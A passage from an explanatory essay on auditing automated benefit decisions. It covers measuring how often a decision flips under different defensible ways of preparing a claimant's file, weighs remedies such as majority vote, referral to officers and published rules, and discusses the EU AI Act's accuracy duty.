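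Tang and colleagues also take Rawls's theory beyond its intended scope by treating an automated system as a small social institution and applying his principles for a just society to it. Rawls wrote that those principles do not cover distributing particular goods to particular people, and he warned against assuming that such administrative decisions resemble the design of society. His account of three kinds of procedural justice is a better guide to an individual's benefit claim than those principles are.

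A definition covers her problem only if it starts from her circumstances rather than the record the software received. Checking whether her decision stays the same under every defensible way of preparing her data meets this requirement, but someone must first settle which ways are defensible.

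## Testing for input effects and reducing them

A public body testing its own system should decide which ways of preparing a file are defensible before it sees any results. A team that already knows a three-month average would change many decisions has a motive to conclude that averages are unsuitable.

### An audit procedure

A public body could test its own system in six steps:

1. List the preparation steps and the current setting for each, including defaults that nobody remembers choosing.
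2. For each step, write down which other settings would be lawful and equally well justified, give the reasons, and publish the list before running any test.
3. Draw a random sample of real files and run each one through every combination of settings, keeping the decision rule fixed. Run the current settings twice, to see how many decisions change when nothing else has.
4. Count the files whose decision changes, which gives the flip rate.
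5. Change facts that ought to matter, such as the size of a wage, and check that the decisions follow.
6. Report the results for each group of claimants and for each file.

Some choices are hard to spot because the people making them may not think of them as design decisions. *One Model Many Scores* gives the examples of a developer who takes the logarithm of incomes because it is common practice and an agency that moves a cutoff after launch because of outside constraints. Caseworkers and welfare advisers should help with the list because they know which pay dates and documents cause trouble.

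Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, propose a similar procedure for auditing whether a model treats groups equally. The auditor declares the configurations, groups and statistical tests before scoring anyone, then reports the range of results across configurations separately from the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people.

### A worked example

Suppose a welfare agency draws 1,000 files at random. It has three choices to test, each with two defensible options: how strictly to match names, how to fill the gap left by a missing payslip, and whether to count income over one month or three. That makes eight preparations. For 52 files, the eight do not all lead to the same decision, so the flip rate is 5.2%. The 95% interval is

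$$0.052 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.052 \times 0.948}{1000}} \approx 0.052 \pm 0.014,$$

or about 3.8% to 6.6%. If the agency decides 200,000 such files a year, between 7,600 and 13,200 people have a decision that depends on the preparation.

The interval accounts only for chance in which files the agency drew, not for choices the team left off its list.

| Choices the team varies | Preparations | Files that change | Flip rate | 95% interval |
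|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching | 2 | 6 | 0.6% | 0.1% to 1.1% |
| Name matching and missing payslips | 4 | 17 | 1.7% | 0.9% to 2.5% |
| Name matching, missing payslips and income period | 8 | 52 | 5.2% | 3.8% to 6.6% |

A team that wanted to hide the problem could leave out the income period and report 1.7%. Every number in its report would be correct, and the interval would make the result look precise. An outsider could catch this only by asking which choices the team had considered and rejected, so the published list should include the rejected choices too.

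Adding models to the list can never lower the number of people they disagree about, but that number may level off. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, compared 500 decision trees trained on the COMPAS reoffending data with a complete set of more than two million good trees. The 500 trees disagreed about 48% of people, and the complete set disagreed about 52%.

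A team can also hide a problem by how it scores a system, which *One Model Many Scores* calls "fairness hacking". In the paper, one model's racial disparity score went from the worst possible to perfect when the researchers changed only how they evaluated it.

Testing every combination from a long list of choices takes many runs, since ten choices with two options each produce 1,024 ways to prepare a file. In the same study, a random 1% of the 61,440 combinations was enough to identify the most influential choices (a correlation of 0.996 with the full analysis), but it was much worse for ranking the minor ones (0.53). An agency could use a small sample to find out which choices deserve a full test, but the sample would miss some files whose decisions change only under a rare combination.

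The agency still has to check that its software responds to the facts. It could take 100 files that the software grants under all eight preparations and add enough wages to put each claimant well over the limit. The software should then refuse all 100. If it refuses only 80, the flip rate may be low partly because the software ignores part of the file.

### Results for individuals and groups

To see how close each decision was, which the overall rate does not show, the agency can count how many of the eight preparations would lead to the claim being granted.

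| Preparations that grant the claim | Files | Files that the agency's current method refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 | 610 | 0 |
| 6 or 7 | 14 | 5 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 11 | 6 |
| 1 or 2 | 27 | 23 |
| None | 338 | 338 |

The agency should first review the five people who are refused under its current method but would be paid under at least six of the eight preparations. To help set such priorities, Frohnapfel and colleagues define a "conflict ratio", the share of models on the losing side of the vote. The ratio works for preparations too. A file granted under three of the eight preparations has a ratio of 3/8, or 0.375. The 11 files in the middle row are the only ones above 0.25. Unlike the flip rate, the share of files above such a threshold does not automatically rise when the agency adds another preparation.

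The 52 files may also be spread unevenly across groups of claimants. Suppose 700 of the claimants are paid monthly and 300 at other intervals, and that 20 of the first group and 32 of the second have unstable decisions. The flip rates are then 2.9% and 10.7%, a difference that the overall rate of 5.2% does not show.

If the agency also wants to test how developers prepared the historical records, it has to train new models and can only estimate each person's instability. Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, worked out how many models this estimate requires. They studied differentially private training, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whose records the developers used. They measured disagreement from 0, when all retrained models agree about a person, to 1, when the models split evenly.

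With 5,000 retrained models, the estimate for one person is within 0.08 of the true value with 95% probability. The number needed grows slowly with the number of people. By their formula, the same precision for 1,000 people at once takes about 14,000 models. These numbers cover the worst case, and a few hundred models may be enough in practice. In a test by Frohnapfel and colleagues on artificial data, 200 models came close to the right answer when each was trained on a different random sample of the records. Models that were all trained on the same records mostly gave the same result, even for people whose outcome was equally likely to go either way.

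Kulynych and colleagues give an example in which 42% of the models with the strongest privacy setting classed a 56-year-old patient's malignant tumour as benign. They also found that decisions about people under 30 in an Indonesian survey depended more on chance than decisions about people in their thirties, so they recommend reporting by group.

An agency that skipped these runs and flagged only the files nearest the income limit could miss files with wrong inputs, because nearness to the limit does not show what put a claimant there. A claimant £5 over the limit may have an accurate file, while one £300 over may have someone else's wages recorded in hers. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a test of this shortcut for a different purpose, finding which decisions on a standard set of income records depended on protected characteristics. When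 one affected and one unaffected decision were picked at random, the affected one was nearer the cutoff about 88% of the time.

### Choosing a remedy

Suppose the audit has found the 52 files. The remedies differ in what they do for those people and in what they cost.

| Remedy | Effect on the 52 files | Extra work for 1,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| One published preparation rule | Each gets the decision the rule gives, though another method would change it | None per file, once the agency has written the rule |
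| Majority vote of the eight preparations | Each gets the result most preparations support; ties need a rule | 7,000 more runs |
| Refer unstable files to an officer | An officer decides all 52 | 7,000 more runs, and 26 hours if each file takes half an hour |
| Check the file with the person | Up to 17 may turn on a fact that she can settle | 7,000 more runs, 17 letters and a delay |
| Save inputs and versions | None, but anyone can rerun the decision later | Storage |

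A published rule is inexpensive and lets people predict their result. It ends accidental variation, such as two offices using different settings, and claimants can rely on it in court, as the student with missing bank statements did in *Mandalia*. It doesn't help people whom the chosen method suits badly. Rules also work better for some kinds of input than others. A rule can specify an income period exactly, but rewriting complaints in one standard style barely made Priest's individual decisions more stable.

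Taking the majority of several runs reduces inconsistency least for the claims on which single runs disagree most. Suppose a language model would grant one claim in 90% of runs and another in 60%, and that the runs are independent. Two single runs would disagree 18% of the time about the first claim and 48% of the time about the second. If the agency instead took the majority of five runs, two majority decisions would disagree only 1.7% of the time about the first claim, but still 43% of the time about the second.

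The result of a vote among preparations also depends on which preparations the agency chooses. Two averages, over three and twelve months, can outvote a single month's figure, but one three-month average could not outvote the figures for the latest and previous months. The vote is also hard to explain to the person it goes against, and every preparation included must be lawful. Including Robodebt's yearly average would have given weight to a method with no legal basis.

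Checking the file with the person is the best remedy for a false or missing record. In the example, 17 of the 52 decisions change with the name matching or the missing payslip. One letter asking "Is this your employer?" or "What did you earn in August?" may settle these. Many of the parents who lost Child Benefit over faulty travel records could have corrected them this way. The other 35 decisions change only when the income period changes too. Those files contain no error for the claimant to correct, and the October total she would be asked to confirm is the figure that counts against her.

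The timing and burden of a check also matter. Unlike Robodebt's demands, a fair check requires only information the person can reasonably find and does not treat silence as an admission.

### What a rerun needs

Nobody can tell whether a decision was stable unless the documents, the prepared input and the software version were saved, though saving them does not make the decision more stable. Zhang and Chu found that this list is incomplete for machine-learning models. They kept the model, the records and the cutoff identical and changed only the arithmetic the computer used when predicting income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission.

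A small language model made the same 204,204 decisions with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on three processors as with more precise 64-bit arithmetic. A faster setting that rounds some numbers more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, and only some of the changed decisions were the same on both. These changes were very few, and the rounding almost never changed the result of a fairness audit.

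Running a larger model in a compressed form, which organisations do to save money, caused a bigger change. The compressed version selected 54% of people on the employment task, compared with 45% for the uncompressed version. It also passed an audit for equal treatment of men and women that the uncompressed version had failed, because the difference between men's and women's selection rates fell from 5.7 to 4.2 percentage points, below the limit of 5. But the compressed version failed too when Zhang and Chu made it select the same number of people as the uncompressed version, so they do not conclude that compression made the model fairer.

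An agency should therefore record the numerical settings and the type of processor along with the model's version. This is easy if the agency runs the model itself. If it rents one, the supplier may change these settings without notice, so the contract must require the supplier to record them. Keeping people's documents for longer creates a privacy risk, so the agency should delete them once the time for appeals has passed.

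### Referring uncertain cases to people

Withholding the automated decision when the alternatives disagree seems the safest remedy. Lockfisch and colleagues tested this with their medical image models, forming groups of two, five and ten that answered only when every member agreed. On most datasets, two such groups agreed with each other more often than two single models did, and a larger share of their answers was correct. But the groups left some images undecided, and on breast ultrasounds, the smallest dataset, stability fell for some designs. On X-rays, the groups also agreed unanimously on some wrong answers, which this method cannot detect.

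Referral can also widen the gap in accuracy between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained models on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, and withheld the predictions in which the models had the least confidence. Average accuracy rose on every dataset. On one, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, withholding half the predictions raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On photographs of faces, where the task was to identify hair colour, the worst-served group's accuracy fell as more predictions were withheld.

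A model can be confidently wrong about a group. For example, a model trained to detect fluid around the lungs may learn to recognise the chest tubes that doctors use to treat it. It can then miss, with high confidence, patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may not have been treated yet.

In a hypothetical example, a model is right about 90 of 100 people in group A and 60 of 100 in group B. The agency refers the 20 least certain cases in each group to an officer. In group A, 8 of those 20 were errors, so the model is right about 78 of the remaining 80, or 97.5%. In group B, where the model makes many of its errors with high confidence, only 10 of the 20 were errors, so it is right about 50 of the remaining 80, or 62.5%. Accuracy on the remaining cases is higher for both groups, but the gap between them grows from 30 to 35 percentage points.

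Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which earlier models had learned misleading shortcuts of this kind, so the effect may be milder elsewhere. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any cases were declined, declining uncertain cases helped all the groups. This training requires knowing which group each person in the training data belongs to.

Some groups may also have more of their cases referred. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that withholding predictions on the basis of confidence affects small subgroups most. Other evidence is mixed. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied systems that predict how school pupils will answer questions. The model declined 19% to 22% of cases for girls, boys and pupils who gave no gender. It declined 15% to 18% for younger year groups and 22% to 29% for older ones, probably because older pupils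 face harder questions.

In the worked example, the agency would refer 10.7% of people with irregular pay intervals and 2.9% of those paid monthly. The people referred wait longer and depend on the judgment of individual officers, while everyone else gets a consistent decision from the software. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Unequal Uncertainty* that such a two-track process can be unlawful in the United Kingdom. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule amounts to indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Pay intervals are not a protected characteristic, but the rule could still be open to challenge if most of the people with irregular intervals were women. Public authorities must also have due regard to equality when they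 design the rule.

They prefer to show the officer every prediction and mark the uncertain ones with a yellow flag. This keeps everyone in the same process and lets the officer see the information in each prediction. The approach is easier to defend in law, but they accept that nobody knows whether it improves decisions. An officer may ignore the flag or treat it as a reason to refuse. They cite evidence that most human overrides of a prediction do no better than chance or favour people who already have an advantage, although a small minority of decision-makers beat the model. They also doubt that the written warnings Wisconsin's highest court required with risk scores in *Loomis* are effective, because judges tend to stay close to a number once they have seen it.

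### Does a different score change the human decision?

The admissions experiment in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* is the most direct test of whether human reviewers pass arbitrary differences on to the people they assess. It took place at a highly selective American university during the 2021–22 admissions cycle, when applicants no longer had to send test scores. The researchers built two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one trained on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate, and each turned its prediction into a score from 1 to 10.

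For each of 19,545 applicants, admissions officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random, without knowing which. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73.2%). For these applicants, the researchers compared admission rates when officers saw the higher score with rates when they saw the lower one.

The higher score raised the probability of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the two scores, and the researchers found no clear effect for any of the demographic groups they examined.

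The data rule out an average effect much larger than one percentage point, but not an effect of one point. The university admitted only about 4% of the disputed applicants who were shown with the lower score, so an effect of that size would raise such an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

The result is encouraging for human review in this kind of setting. The officers were experienced, and they also read essays and recommendation letters. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications to look at and never used it as a cutoff. The experiment cannot show whether the officers ignored the score or gave it weight while discounting small differences in it.

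A benefit officer is usually in a different position. If the law sets an income limit and the software supplies the income figure, the officer has little reason to weigh that figure against anything else. The experiment also varied only the score, and its officers saw the same application either way, whereas a reviewer cannot correct for a payslip that was left out when the file was prepared.

Evidence from other settings is mixed. According to the same article, child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used their own judgment alongside a risk score cut the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20% to 9%. In Kentucky, judges replaced the recommended bail condition with a harsher one more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. An agency that relies on human review should therefore run its own version of the test by preparing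 some files in two defensible ways and showing officers one version at random. If the final decisions depend on which version officers saw, the review is not protecting people from the effects of file preparation.

### The AI Act's accuracy duty and the multiplicity proposal

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, to design them for "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and for consistent performance throughout their use. The Act does not define accuracy, but the European Commission says in its request for technical standards that the word means a system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and that the share of correct predictions is only one way to measure this. Two other provisions require providers to report a system's accuracy for specific persons or groups in their technical documentation and,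 "when appropriate", in their instructions to the organisations that use it.

In February 2026 Frohnapfel and colleagues proposed using predictive multiplicity to meet these duties. They argue that if equally accurate models are evenly divided in their predictions about a person, none can make a reliable prediction about her, however accurate they are on average. A provider would keep a modest number of alternative models and give the user organisation a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each new person. If the ratio is high, the organisation would involve a human instead of relying on the system alone.

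The proposal is practical because it works with any type of model and needs only repeated training. The legal argument is less secure. The Act refers to specific persons *or groups* of persons, so a provider could argue that reporting accuracy by age and sex is enough. The researchers say their advice to user organisations goes beyond what the Act requires of those organisations. They also say it is unclear how a provider could identify the relevant individuals before anyone uses the system.

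Their definition of a comparable model is also loose. In their experiment on American employment data, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, and they accepted any model within ten percentage points of that. Some of the disagreement they measured may therefore come from less accurate models, and an organisation that used the same margin would refer people to officers unnecessarily.

The proposal would also miss the problem of the two October pay days. All the alternative models would receive the same monthly total, and they could all classify her as earning too much. To catch it, the organisation would have to run the same test on different preparations of her file. Only the organisation may be able to do this, since the provider often does not know how an agency assembles its records.

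No regulator appears to require either test. The EU has postponed the accuracy duty, and the technical standards still being written could include such a measure. New York City requires employers to obtain bias audits of automated hiring tools, but those audits compare selection rates between groups and do not compare individual decisions. A Canadian federal department could measure a flip rate during the testing that its directive requires before launch, but it does not have to.
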